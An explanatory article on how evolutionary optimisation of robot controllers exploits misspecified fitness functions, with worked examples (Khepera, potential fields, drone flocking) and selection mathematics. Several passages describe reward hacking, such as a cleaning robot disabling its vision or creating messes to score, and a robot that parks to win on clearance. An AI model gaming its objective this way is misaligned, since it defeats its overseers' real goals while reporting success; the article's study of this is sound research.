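# How evolutionary optimisation of robot controllers exploits misspecified objectives

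## Controllers, scores and intended goals

Evolutionary robotics uses a search procedure that imitates natural selection to design part of a robot, usually its control program and sometimes its body as well. The engineer writes a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, rather than programming the behaviour directly, and a computer evolves the adjustable numbers in the robot's program to raise the score. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that machines able to learn would be too difficult for a human to design directly. The first experiments on adaptive behaviour in autonomous robots came in the early 1990s. The method often works well, but the search maximises whatever the formula scores, which can include behaviour the engineer never wanted.

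In a simple case, a small two-wheeled robot must cross a room without hitting anything. Its *controller* is the part of its software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the *controller parameters* are the numbers that determine which command each reading produces. In one of the field's best-known experiments, which Floreano and Keller describe, the robot was a Khepera, a disc about 5 cm across with six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. Each sensor fed its own input neuron, and each of the eight input neurons connected to two output neurons, one for each wheel, giving sixteen weighted connections. A large positive weight from a left sensor to the left wheel speeds up that wheel when something comes near on the left, so the robot veers right, away from it. With other weights, the robot spins on the spot or drives into the wall.

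Other controllers contain different numbers, such as the timing of the legs in a walking robot or the strengths of attraction and repulsion in a potential-field controller. A controller can have many such numbers. Doncieux and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics*, cite a simulated football-playing robot for which an evolutionary algorithm tuned 500 parameters.

A *trial* is one period in which the robot runs with one setting of its parameters. It can take place in a real room or in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot would move and what its sensors would read. Most researchers simulate at least partly, because physical trials can't be sped up and hardware wears out. Doncieux and colleagues estimate that a few hundred trials are realistic on a physical robot. The Khepera experiment went well beyond that, running every controller on the real robot, with 80 controllers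 over 50 generations making at least 4,000 trials.

### What the engineer writes down

The *intended goal* is what the engineer wants to happen, for example that the robot reaches the far wall without touching anything. It need not be written down. The *objective* is the formula or program that scores a candidate controller. In an evolutionary algorithm it is called the *fitness function*, and it usually produces one number for a whole trial. Few intended goals can be measured directly, so the fitness function has to rely on *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the goal, such as wheel speed, distance covered or a sensor reading.

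The Khepera experiment had a fitness function short enough to work through by hand. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, give its value at each moment as

f = mean(v_L, v_R) × (1 − √|v_L − v_R|) × (1 − s)

where v_L and v_R are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest current reading of the distance sensors, which rises as an obstacle gets nearer. The fitness of the trial is the average of f over all its time steps. Suppose that speeds and readings both run from 0 to 1. A robot that drives straight at half speed over open floor earns 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. One that pivots around a stationary wheel, with speeds 1 and 0, earns 0.5 × 0 = 0. One that pushes its nose against a wall with both wheels turning at full speed earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. So each factor closes off a cheap way of scoring on the others. Take away the last one and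 the robot at the wall gets full marks.

None of the three factors measures whether the robot gets anywhere. Nelson and colleagues call such terms behavioural, because they measure how the robot acts. An aggregate term measures what the robot has accomplished, regardless of how. For the room, it could simply be 1 for reaching the far wall and 0 otherwise. Many fitness functions mix the two kinds. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* describes a score similar to the room example. Simulated creatures move between two rooms for 500 time steps. A creature earns 1 point for passing through the gate and loses 0.075 for each time step in which it collides with another. A passage counts only if the creature has not passed through the gate in the preceding 100 steps. Without that condition, a creature could collect points by shuffling back and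 forth across the threshold.

### The loop

A *genetic algorithm* works on a population of parameter settings at once. It stores each setting as a string called a genome. In the Khepera experiment, the genome was a sequence of bits that encoded the connection weights. The first generation of genomes is random, so the robot's behaviour is random too. The robot runs a trial with each genome in turn, and the fitness function gives each trial a numerical score.

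Selection then gives genomes with higher fitness more offspring, and the engineer chooses how many more. Under one common rule, roulette-wheel selection, a genome's chance of being picked equals its share of the population's total fitness. In a population of three with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. *Evolutionary autonomous agents and the nature of apraxia* reports an experiment of this kind, which used a simulated Khepera and started with a hundred random individuals.

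The algorithm then varies the selected genomes. Recombination, or crossover, joins a stretch of one parent's string to a stretch of another's. Mutation changes characters at random. The resulting genomes form the next generation, which goes through trial, scoring and selection again. According to Nelson and colleagues, much of the research uses populations of 20 to 100 and needs 20 to 300 generations, though some runs take thousands.

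The experiments in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* used an evolutionary algorithm without recombination. Each of 20 genomes produced one mutated copy, with each bit initially having a 2 per cent chance of changing. The copy replaced the worst parent if it scored higher than that parent. The researchers averaged each robot's fitness over 16 trials early in the run and 32 trials later on, which makes it harder for a bad controller to survive because of one lucky start.

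An *evolution strategy* follows the same cycle but treats the parameters as real numbers and relies mainly on small random perturbations rather than on splicing strings. For the Khepera, it could start with one list of sixteen weights, make fifty copies with a little noise added to every weight, run them all, and move the list towards the average of the best-scoring copies. More elaborate versions, such as the CMA-ES algorithm used to optimise the 500 football parameters, also adjust the size and direction of the noise as they run.

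In the standard set-up, both kinds of algorithm receive only the score from each trial. If one controller scores 0.41 and another 0.38, the algorithm ranks the first higher. The calculation doesn't include the robot's path across the floor, the state of the furniture or the engineer's reason for wanting the room crossed. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection methods in evolutionary robotics, disputes this as a general account of the field. Some newer methods do use a description of the robot's behaviour in selection, although somebody has to write that description too.

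In the Khepera experiments, the search had only a fitness score to work from, yet it adapted the robots to their sensor layout and refresh rate, neither of which was in the formula. The robot was round and could drive equally well in either direction, and the fitness function did not favour one. Yet in every replicate the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front, because those that led with the two-sensor side ran into corners more often and left fewer descendants. They also settled at about half of their top speed, although the first factor of the formula rewards speed. Floreano and Keller explain why when they describe what happened after the experimenters forced the robots to go faster. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a fast robot detected the wall too late. The search adapted to the sensor layout and refresh rate because they affected the score. This helped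 the engineers here, but the same process will adapt just as readily to a gap in the formula.

### Ranking a failure above a success

An objective is *misspecified* if it ranks some failure of the intended goal above some success. Formally, there are behaviours a and b such that a fails the goal, b achieves it, and F(a) > F(b), where F is the fitness function.

If the Khepera formula is used in the room instead of the maze, a robot that never crosses the room can score nearly twice as much as one that does. Robot A drives in wide circles on a clear patch of floor, with its left wheel at 0.82, its right wheel at 0.78 and no obstacle ever within sensor range. Its score is 0.80 × (1 − √0.04) × 1 = 0.64. Robot B drives between the chairs to the far wall without touching anything. It has to slow down, steer and pass close to obstacles, so at a typical moment its mean speed is 0.6, its wheels differ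 by 0.09 and its strongest sensor reads 0.2. Its score is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.34.

The formula worked in the maze its designers used. That maze was a closed loop of corridor, so a robot that kept moving fast, fairly straight and clear of the walls could do little except travel round it. Whether a formula is misspecified therefore depends on the environment as well as the goal, and an engineer can cause misspecification by changing the environment alone.

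A penalty that looks strict can go wrong in the same way. If the robot earned 1 point per crossing and lost 0.075 per collision, two crossings with ten collisions in total would score 1.25, while one clean crossing would score only 1. This ranks a failure above a success if the engineer meant "without hitting anything" literally, but it may be an acceptable trade-off if the engineer meant "without hitting things much".

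Robot A's circling is an *exploit*, a behaviour or configuration of parameters that scores well on the objective but fails the intended goal. *Reward hacking* occurs when an optimiser or a trained system finds and uses an exploit. A misspecified objective leads to reward hacking only if an exploit is physically possible for the robot and the search finds it.

### Search failures, side effects and exploits

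An evolved robot can behave in unwanted ways even when its scoring formula is right, and when the formula is at fault, the robot may still have done its job. Much of the vocabulary for these cases comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning that uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The paper separates accidents caused by a wrong objective, which can happen even with perfect learning, from those that arise in the learning process although the objective is right. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) reconsiders the same problems for a version of the robot whose controller was produced by evolution.

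In a *search failure*, the good solution would have scored best, but the algorithm never found it. If the room-crossing robot scores 1 for reaching the far wall and 0 otherwise, and the search starts with 80 random controllers in a cluttered room, very likely all 80 will score 0. Selection then has no basis for preferring one controller to another, and the population does not improve. Nelson and colleagues call such controllers sub-minimally competent. A search can also get stuck later, at a local optimum, where every small change to the parameters lowers the score although a large change would raise it. Lehman points out that this can happen even when the objective is correct, and that the behaviour at which the search stops may not be what anyone wanted. A score that reliably judges finished robots can still be a poor guide to producing them. In earlier experiments by Lehman and Stanley,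 which Doncieux and colleagues review, the search did better when it favoured behaviours unlike those it had already tried and used the performance score only to recognise a good solution.

Engineers commonly fix a search failure by rewarding partial progress, such as the distance covered towards the far wall. This lets the population start improving, but distance is only a proxy for the intended goal. In a room with partitions, the robot closest to the far wall in a straight line may be in a dead end. Rewarding partial progress can therefore introduce a misspecified objective, whereas the original score of 1 or 0 was hard to exploit, although it was also hard to search on.

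A *side effect* is harm caused while achieving the intended goal. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room delivers the box but probably knocks over a vase of water in its path. An engineer who anticipates this can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and an objective that covers only the task gives no weight to any of them.

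In an exploit, the robot scores well without achieving the intended goal. Several plausible proxies would allow the cleaning robot to do this. If it is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can shut off its vision or cover the messes with something opaque. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. A designer might also reward bleach consumption because cleaner offices normally use more bleach, but that correlation can break once the robot optimises for consumption, since it can pour the bleach down the drain.

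Lehman distinguishes side effects from reward hacking by whether the robot achieved the desired objective. Side effects are collateral damage from achieving it, whereas reward hacking raises fitness without achieving it. Both come from an incomplete or incorrect fitness formula, and how a behaviour is classified depends on how the goal is stated. If the goal is "cross the room", a robot that shoves a chair aside and arrives has succeeded with a side effect. If the goal is "cross the room without hitting anything", the same run is a failure, and it counts as reward hacking if it scores highly. Search failure is easier to identify, at least where the engineer can build a good controller by hand and score it the same way. A higher score than the evolved winner's means the search was at fault, while a lower one points to the formula.

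Misspecified objectives are easy to see in evolutionary robotics because the score is explicit, often a one-line formula that anyone can recompute. Observers can also watch the winning behaviour and compare what the robot did with what the formula rewarded.

However, the published record is incomplete. Lehman reports that nearly everyone who practises evolutionary computation has encountered reward hacking, and that they usually patch the fitness function and run the experiment again, sometimes patching the next exploit as well. Researchers often leave this out of their papers because it happens before the polished experiment begins and can look like their own mistake. Side effects are recorded even less often because most simulated arenas contain only walls and the objects of the task, so the robot has nothing else to damage.

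## Tuning a potential-field controller with a genetic algorithm

Each of the sixteen weights in the Khepera's controller means little by itself, but a potential-field controller can have as few as two adjustable numbers, both with a plain physical meaning. Simple arithmetic is then enough to work out how changing one of them affects the robot's behaviour and its score. Researchers have tuned such controllers with evolutionary algorithms since at least 2000. When they write the fitness function, they all face the problem that a robot can often make itself safer by making less progress.

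### Attraction, repulsion and their faults

An *artificial potential field* makes the goal attract the robot and the obstacles repel it. The roboticist Oussama Khatib introduced the method in 1986, and Padilla Castañeda, Savage and colleagues, in *Local Autonomous Robot Navigation using Potential Fields*, set out its usual form. With k_a and k_r for the two adjustable numbers, the formulas are

U_att = ½ k_a d²

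U_rep = ½ k_r (1/p − 1/p₀)² when p ≤ p₀, and 0 when p > p₀

Here d is the distance from the robot to the goal, p is the distance from the robot to an obstacle, and p₀ is the distance beyond which the obstacle has no effect. The attractive gain k_a sets the strength of the pull, and the repulsive gain k_r sets the strength of the push. U is a potential, which one can picture as the height of a landscape. The goal lies at the bottom of a wide bowl and each obstacle is a steep hill. The robot moves downhill, and the slope gives the forces:

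F_att = k_a d, towards the goal

F_rep = k_r (1/p − 1/p₀) / p², away from the obstacle

The pull weakens steadily as the robot nears the goal. The push is zero at distance p₀ from an obstacle and rises steeply as the robot gets closer. With p₀ = 2 m and k_r = 1, it is 0.5 at one metre and 6 at half a metre. The controller continuously adds the pull and all the pushes as vectors and moves the robot in the direction of the sum. In some versions the sum is the robot's velocity, as in *Optimization of Artificial Potential Fields by Genetic Algorithm for Autonomous Mobile Robot* (Benali, Chebi and Benaissa, 2024).

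The method takes little computation and needs no planned route, but the robot stops wherever the forces cancel, which may not be at the goal. Suppose a wide box stands squarely between the robot and the goal. The goal pulls the robot straight ahead and the box pushes it straight back, with no sideways force, so it halts in front of the box. This stopping point is a *local minimum* of the potential, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. No choice of k_a and k_r gets the robot round the box. A larger k_r makes it halt further back, and with k_r at zero it drives into the box.

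Narrow corridors can make the robot oscillate. In a corridor 2 m wide whose walls repel within 2 m, the pushes from the two walls cancel in the middle. If the robot is a small distance y off the centre line, the formula sends it back at a speed of about 4k_r × y. A controller that updates the velocity ten times a second therefore moves it 0.4k_r × y between updates. With k_r = 1, the robot removes 40 per cent of the error at each update and settles in the middle. With k_r = 4, it overshoots to 0.6y on the other side and zigzags down the corridor in shrinking swings. Above k_r = 5, each swing is wider than the last. *Optimization of potential field parameters using genetic algorithm* uses evolution to estimate the parameters for cases that include long, thin corridors.

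An obstacle near the goal can also make the goal unreachable. As the robot approaches, the pull of the goal fades towards zero while the push from the obstacle grows, and the two balance before the robot arrives. *On the use of optimal search algorithms with artificial potential field* (2018), a thesis on robot football, gives this fault and local minima as reasons to look beyond the basic method. Padilla Castañeda and colleagues describe Ge and Cui's remedy from 2000, which multiplies the repulsive potential by a power of the distance to the goal. The push then vanishes at the goal, where the total potential is lowest, but local minima can remain elsewhere.

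### What the genome contains

For a controller with one attractive and one repulsive gain, a genome is a pair of numbers such as (1, 0.864). Mutation might change this pair to (1, 0.9). Recombination with (0.2, 6.75) might produce (1, 6.75), which combines the first parent's attractive gain with the second's repulsive gain. Benali and colleagues evolve a population of 50 such pairs over 100 generations.

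Padilla Castañeda and colleagues describe a much longer genome. Their simulated robot crosses a five-room floor, mapped as 40 by 40 cells, and discovers randomly scattered obstacles as it moves. A single attracting point cannot lead a robot round a large obstacle, so four auxiliary points near the goal also attract it. Each of the five attracting points has its own gain, as does each of up to 155 obstacle cells. The genome stores these 160 gains, each between 0 and 1,000, in 20 bits apiece, for a total of 3,200 bits. Mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1 per cent, so it changes an average of 32 bits per copy.

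The genetic algorithm runs while the robot drives. In each generation, it calculates where each of 50 genomes would send the robot next, scores those positions, and moves the robot to the best one. Each genome is therefore scored on a single next position, whereas most evolutionary robotics scores a whole trial. A run ends after at most 200 steps.

### A robot that wins by staying parked

The simplest possible room is a straight line. A robot starts at 0 m, its goal is at 10 m, and a wall at 11 m repels it within 2 m. The robot's velocity equals the net force. With the robot at position x, its distance to the wall is p = 11 − x, and

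velocity = k_a (10 − x) − k_r (1/p − 1/2) / p²

where the second term applies only when p is below 2 m. The robot runs freely for the first 9 m, then slows as the push builds up, and comes to rest where the two terms are equal. Since 10 − x is the same as p − 1, that happens where

k_r/k_a = p² (p − 1) / (1/p − 1/2)

For p = 1.2 the right-hand side is 1.44 × 0.2 / 0.333, or 0.864. A robot whose repulsive gain is 0.864 times its attractive gain therefore stops 1.2 m from the wall, which is 0.2 m short of the goal. Where the robot stops depends only on the ratio of the gains, though their size determines how quickly it gets there.

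The engineer wants the robot to reach the goal and keep a sensible distance from walls, and writes

fitness = c × (smallest clearance) − (final distance to the goal)

where c is a weight that says how many metres of progress one metre of clearance is worth. The robot never overshoots its stopping point, so its smallest clearance is its final one, p. Its final distance to the goal is p − 1. The fitness is then cp − (p − 1), which simplifies to 1 + (c − 1)p. Four settings of the gains give these scores:

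| Setting | Clearance p | Distance from goal | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_r/k_a = 0.296 | 1.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| k_r/k_a = 0.864 | 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| k_r/k_a = 6.75 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| k_a = 0 | 11 m | 10 m | −4.5 | 12 |

In the last row, the attractive gain is zero and the wall is too far away to repel the robot, so it stays where it started. This robot ranks by far the worst of the four with c = 0.5 and by far the best with c = 2. The order of the three robots that drive to the goal also changes with c = 2, and the one that stops furthest from the goal ranks highest among them.

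The order reverses at c = 1 because the goal and the wall lie in the same direction, so each metre the robot stays back from the wall also keeps it a metre further from the goal. That metre adds c points for clearance and subtracts 1 point for distance, a net change of c − 1. Staying back therefore lowers the score when c is below 1 and raises it when c is above 1, in which case the point on the line furthest from the wall scores highest. When c is exactly 1, all four robots score 1, so the scores give no basis for selecting among them.

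An engineer who thinks of a robot brushing past furniture could reasonably give clearance a weight of 2, so that it matters twice as much as the last few centimetres of approach. The weight was meant for choices between 1.1 and 1.5 m of clearance, but the formula also applies the same weight at 11 m.

Repeated selection can reach the parked robot in small steps, without having to find it by chance, because smaller values of k_a give slower robots and higher scores, all the way down to zero. For example, if the trial lasts 60 seconds and k_a is 0.01, the robot covers only about 4.5 m before time runs out. Its clearance is then 6.5 m and its score with c = 2 is 7.5.

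As with the Khepera formula, the room matters as much as the score. Suppose the robot starts at a distance L from the goal and D from the nearest obstacle, and the tightest gap on a successful route leaves a clearance of m. A robot that arrives scores cm. A parked one scores cD − L. Parking wins when

c > L / (D − m)

On the line, the threshold is 10 / (11 − 1) = 1. In a cluttered room where the robot also has 10 m to go but starts 4 m from the nearest obstacle, and the tightest gap leaves 1.5 m, the threshold is 10 / (4 − 1.5) = 4. A weight of 2 therefore makes parking worthwhile on the line but not in the room.

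The low weight also has a weakness. With c = 0.5, a robot with k_r = 0 gets the highest score on the line, 0.5, by stopping exactly at the goal. The wall is behind the goal, so a robot does not need repulsion in this test, and the fitness function rewards switching it off. That robot reaches the goal on the line but would drive straight into a box placed in its path.

### How published studies weigh progress against safety

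The parked robot scores best because the formula adds clearance and distance, so enough of one can make up for any lack of the other. Padilla Castañeda and colleagues multiply them instead. Their algorithm minimises the remaining distance to the goal times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the distance to the nearest obstacle grows, and a collision scores a flat 2,000. Because the clearance factor never reaches zero, the robot can get a perfect score of zero only by arriving at the goal, however much clearance it has elsewhere.

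The clearance in their formula also has a maximum of 5, because the robot's simulated sensors cover only a small square of cells. The program uses this value whenever the sensors detect nothing. The researchers plotted the objective over a range of distances and clearances and confirmed that it still slopes towards the goal when the clearance is at its maximum. They were able to check the formula itself for the same kind of fault that ruins the function on the line, without first having to observe bad behaviour in a robot.

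Their objective has no term for the length of the route, although they name minimum travel distance as one of the two main marks of a good path. In ten test runs with the auxiliary points at fixed places, the robot collided once, and its other nine paths were on average 22.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible. When the algorithm could also move the auxiliary points, all ten runs were free of collisions, but the paths were on average 37.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and one was 75.6 per cent longer. The researchers attribute this to the larger search space, in which the algorithm is more likely to settle on a mediocre solution, which would make it a search failure. The objective may also be partly responsible, since it does not penalise a detour as long as each next position scores well. They also placed two intermediate goals by hand on every route, to get the robot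 round the corridor corner and through the right door, so the robot did not have to rely on the evolved gains alone in the hardest parts of the floor.

Another approach avoids choosing a weight at the start. Vadakkepat, Tan and Wang (2000), in *Evolutionary artificial potential fields and their application in real time robot path*, used four separate fitness functions for goal, obstacle, smoothness and path-length factors. Padilla Castañeda and colleagues instead describe the same work as using three measures, which are error to the target, number of collisions along a candidate path and total path length. They point out that counting collisions requires knowing the obstacles' locations in advance. The algorithm tuned parameters in the obstacles' potential functions, and an added escape force helped the robot out of local minima. In simulations with moving obstacles and goals, the researchers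 found the method efficient and robust. Moving the obstacles and goals can expose gains that suit only one layout, but it is less likely to expose a flaw in the four factors if the same factors also define good performance.

The method went on to real hardware in robot football, where cubes 7.5 cm across play on a small pitch under an overhead camera. Vadakkepat, Lee and Liu (2001), in *Application of evolutionary artificial potential field in robot soccer system*, tested the evolved functions as robots tracked and kicked a ball while others competed for it. Liu (2006), in *Dynamic Path Planning of Multiple Mobile Robots*, gives the formulas of a later version. The pull is 1/D, where D is the gap between the robot and its target, so it strengthens as the robot closes in, the opposite of Khatib's. The push from an obstacle is

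1 / (sD)ⁿ

where D is now the gap to the obstacle, s is a scale factor (Liu's own symbol is p) and n is an exponent. The algorithm tunes s and n, along with two numbers that control the escape force. That force switches on when the pull and the push nearly cancel, and acts at right angles to the push, so the robot slides sideways out of the trap.

Liu varied each parameter in turn and plotted the robot's path past stationary obstacles. A smaller s gave a wider detour, but s had little influence above 0.3, and the path stopped changing from 0.5 upwards. The formula explains this pattern. With n = 3 and an obstacle 10 cm away, the push is 1 for s = 0.1, 0.125 for s = 0.2, 0.037 for s = 0.3 and 0.008 for s = 0.5. A target 50 cm away pulls with a strength of 0.02, so at s = 0.5 the pull is 2.5 times the push and the robot barely turns aside for the obstacle.

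A path that stays close to the obstacles is shorter but less safe than one that keeps its distance. Liu concludes that the right values depend on the situation and that the engineer may have to fine-tune them. For real matches, Liu recommends small values of both s and n because the other robots move. That advice comes from the engineer's knowledge of the game, since a test with stationary obstacles does not reward leaving room to react.

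An algorithm with several objectives keeps every candidate that no other candidate *dominates*, meaning that no other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the line, with clearance and distance to the goal as the two measures, this rule keeps all four robots in the table, from the one that stops 0.1 m short to the parked one, because the robots that stop closer to the goal have less clearance. Adding path length and smoothness as measures would not remove the parked robot, which travels no distance and makes no jerky turns. The algorithm therefore only postpones the choice of c until after the run, when somebody has to pick one robot from the set. This is an improvement if a person looks at the candidates, because the parked robot is then easy to recognise, but if a program picks the winner by a preset priority, the trade-off is again fixed before anyone sees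 the candidates.

The football robots had another protection. In Liu's formulas the pull has no adjustable gain, so no genome can switch it off. A genome could still hold the robot back with an enormous push, but when s is between 0.1 and 0.5 the push falls off quickly with distance. These limits on the genome mattered as much here as the choice of what to score. However, none of the four factors from 2000 is specific to football, so a robot could plan a short, smooth and safe path to the ball and still arrive after an opponent or on the wrong side of the ball to shoot.

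Benali and colleagues recently compared hand-set and evolved gains for the basic two-gain controller in a simulated area of 10 by 10 m, with 20 fixed obstacles, with 10 fixed and 10 moving ones, and with 20 of each. *Optimization of Artificial Potential Fields Using Genetic Algorithm for Autonomous Mobile Robot*, an abstract from the same laboratory, reports that with evolved gains the same controller arrived in 16.1 seconds instead of 18.8, after driving 6.43 m instead of 7.61 m. The average speed was about 0.40 m/s in both cases, so the evolved robot saved time by taking a shorter route. The abstract also reports fewer collisions but doesn't give a count.

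Benali and colleagues describe their cost function only as one "based on navigation efficiency", so it is unclear whether it penalises near misses. If efficiency means time and distance, the search favours shorter paths, which may well pass closer to the 20 obstacles. They compare the evolved robot with a conventional one but do not mention checking for solutions that score well and drive badly. All of their runs were in simulation, and they leave trials in warehouses, cities and rescue work for later.

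### Thirty drones and a fitness with six factors

*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) gives a much fuller account of what the optimiser did with its objective. The researchers wanted drones to flock inside a bounded area without central control. Each drone computes its own velocity from its neighbours' positions and speeds. As in a potential field, close neighbours repel each other. An alignment term makes nearby drones match velocities, and virtual agents at the walls turn the flock back inwards. The controller has 11 parameters, including the range and strength of the repulsion.

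The researchers searched for good parameter values with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that also tuned the 500-parameter simulated football player. Each run had a population of 100 and lasted 150 generations, for a total of 15,000 evaluations. Each evaluation simulated 100 drones for ten minutes in a square 250 m across, and a run took between two and six days on a supercomputer. The researchers ran the search at least three times for each of three flocking speeds, 4, 6 and 8 m/s, and the repeats converged on very similar solutions.

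The fitness is the product of six factors, each between 0 and 1. They measure flying speed, collisions between drones, excursions beyond the walls, how well neighbouring drones' directions agree, the size of the groups, and the number of drones out of contact with all others. Because the factors are multiplied, the fitness is low if any one of them is low. The speed factor is zero when the average speed falls below 2.5 m/s, which is 62.5 per cent of the 4 m/s target. A stationary flock would therefore have a fitness of zero, even though it avoided every collision.

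The collision factor is much more forgiving. It equals

(a / (φ + a))², with a = 0.00003

where φ is the fraction of time that pairs of drones spend within 3 m of each other, averaged over all pairs. A hundred drones make 4,950 pairs, and ten minutes of flight gives 2.97 million pair-seconds. If a single pair spends one second too close, φ is about 0.00000034 and the factor drops to 0.978. The flock loses 2.2 per cent of its fitness for what, outdoors, could be two wrecked drones. It can earn that back by raising the agreement in direction from 0.90 to 0.92.

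Vásárhelyi and colleagues explain why they accepted this trade-off. A collision factor that dropped sharply to zero would have been as hard to search on as the room score of 1 or 0. A gradual factor is easier to search on, but it penalises collisions only modestly, while the real task forbids them. The optimiser therefore gives no special priority to flocks without collisions. It packs the drones as densely as it can, because a dense flock stays connected and its members fly in closer agreement, but dense packing leaves less margin for error.

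The best runs at the three speeds scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.80 with a collision factor of exactly 1, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers simulated each winning setting another 100 times with fresh random disturbances, the average fitness fell to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, and occasional collisions appeared. In a further test at 32 m/s, the best run scored 0.89, but the average was 0.63, with 3.5 collisions per run. Those collisions disappeared when the researchers cut the communication delay below one second and gave the drones enough radio range.

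The objective was misspecified by the definition used here, since it could rank a tight flock with rare collisions above a looser one with none. The case was mild because the evolved controllers did produce flocking. The researchers also learned from the search, unexpectedly, that soft repulsion over a long range works better than hard repulsion at close range. The fitness function did not specify a destination, and in an empty arena the real drones mostly flew in circles or back and forth along the diagonals. This would be a failure for a delivery fleet but was acceptable for flocking.

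For the outdoor flights, the researchers strengthened the repulsion in the winning parameters by hand and also increased the alignment to damp oscillations, accepting a sparser and more sluggish flock. They had considered running the search again instead, with a larger collision radius or a longer communication delay, either of which would have made the optimiser keep the drones further apart. With the adjusted settings, thirty drones flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time at up to 8 m/s without a collision, and the closest any two came in the flights they analysed was about 5 m. They report that these safer settings reduced the agreement in direction that their fitness function rewards.

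## How selection widens the gap between score and goal

On the line with a clearance weight of 2, the parked robot scores 12, while the two robots that stop closest to the goal score 2.1 and 2.2. An engineer who read that table would notice the mistake and change the weight. A genetic algorithm instead uses the scores to set the number of offspring every generation, so the mistake can compound. Whether and how fast it does depends on how score and goal vary together across the population.

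### The Price equation

George Price, working in London, derived a general equation for how natural selection changes the average of any measurable trait. The change from one generation to the next equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by the average fitness, plus a correction for offspring that differ from their parents:

change in mean(z) = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + mean(w × δ) / mean(w)

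Here z is the trait, w is fitness, and δ is the average change in the trait from an individual to its offspring. The covariance is the mean of w × z minus the product of the means of w and z. It is positive when fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait and negative when they tend to have less.

If z measures the intended goal, the first term gives the effect of selection on the goal. Let z be 1 for a robot that stops within 0.25 m of the goal and 0 for any other. The four robots on the line have fitnesses of 2.1, 2.2, 2.5 and 12, and only the first two arrive. If the population starts with equal shares of each, then

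mean(w) = (2.1 + 2.2 + 2.5 + 12) / 4 = 4.7

mean(w × z) = (2.1 + 2.2) / 4 = 1.075

Cov(w, z) = 1.075 − 4.7 × 0.5 = −1.275

change in mean(z) = −1.275 / 4.7 = −0.27

With roulette-wheel selection and no mutation, the share of robots that arrive therefore falls from 50 to 23 per cent in one generation. This changes the covariance to −1.45 and mean fitness to 8.48, so the share drops by another 17 points in the next generation.

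| Generation | Robots that arrive | Parked robots | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 23% | 64% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 90% | 11.1 |
| 3 | 1% | 98% | 11.8 |

An engineer who plotted only the last column would see a successful run.

The sign of the covariance determines whether arrivals rise or fall, and selection pressure determines how fast. Adding 100 to every score leaves the covariance at −1.275 but raises mean fitness to 104.7, so arrivals fall only from 50 to 48.8 per cent in the first generation. If robots had offspring in proportion to their rank, from 1 for the lowest score to 4 for the highest, arrivals would fall to 30 per cent. Both changes slow the loss but don't stop it. With a clearance weight of 0.5, arrivals instead rise from 50 to 65 per cent. The fitnesses in this case are 5.45, 5.40, 5.25 and 0.5, after adding 5 to each score because roulette-wheel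 selection needs positive numbers.

The second term accounts for mutation. If mutation gave one in ten copies of the parked robot enough attraction to reach the goal, the share of robots that arrive in the first generation would be about 6 percentage points higher than under selection alone. Small mutations are unlikely to do this on the line. Even without repulsion, a robot needs an attractive gain of at least 0.06 to get within 0.25 m of the goal in a 60-second trial. A robot with a much smaller gain moves slowly and still scores well for staying away from the wall.

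### When score and goal mostly agree

Across the four robots, score and arrival have a correlation of about −0.6. A competent engineer's score will usually do better than that. Suppose instead that the correlation is +0.6 and that score and goal are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and the same straight-line relationship holds from the worst candidates to the best. Measure both in standard deviations from the population average. A candidate with score s then has an expected goal value of 0.6s. If the engineer tests some number of random candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages are:

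| Candidates tested | Score of the winner | Goal value of the winner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The shortfall is always 0.4 times the score, so it grows as larger searches find higher scores, but performance on the goal still improves. A candidate that scores 1.54 has about a 1 in 8 chance of being worse than average on the goal, while one that scores 3.24 has less than a 1 in 100 chance.

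In about 30 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of candidates, the one with the higher score is worse on the goal. This score is badly misspecified by that measure, but the search still benefits the engineer because the errors are as likely to favour a good candidate as a bad one. Performance on the goal can fall as the search continues only if the straight-line relationship between score and goal no longer holds among the highest scores.

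### How the goal can fall

Rare but enormous errors may determine which candidates are selected. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) mainly study language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but two of their theorems cover plain selection by score. They define the score as the goal value plus an error, keep only candidates scoring above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. The result depends on the error's *tail*, or how quickly the chance of a large error shrinks as its size increases. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavy tail, and the goal's own tail is much lighter, the average goal value of the selected candidates returns to that of the whole population. If the error is independent but its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and the goal has no upper limit,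 the average goal value rises without limit.

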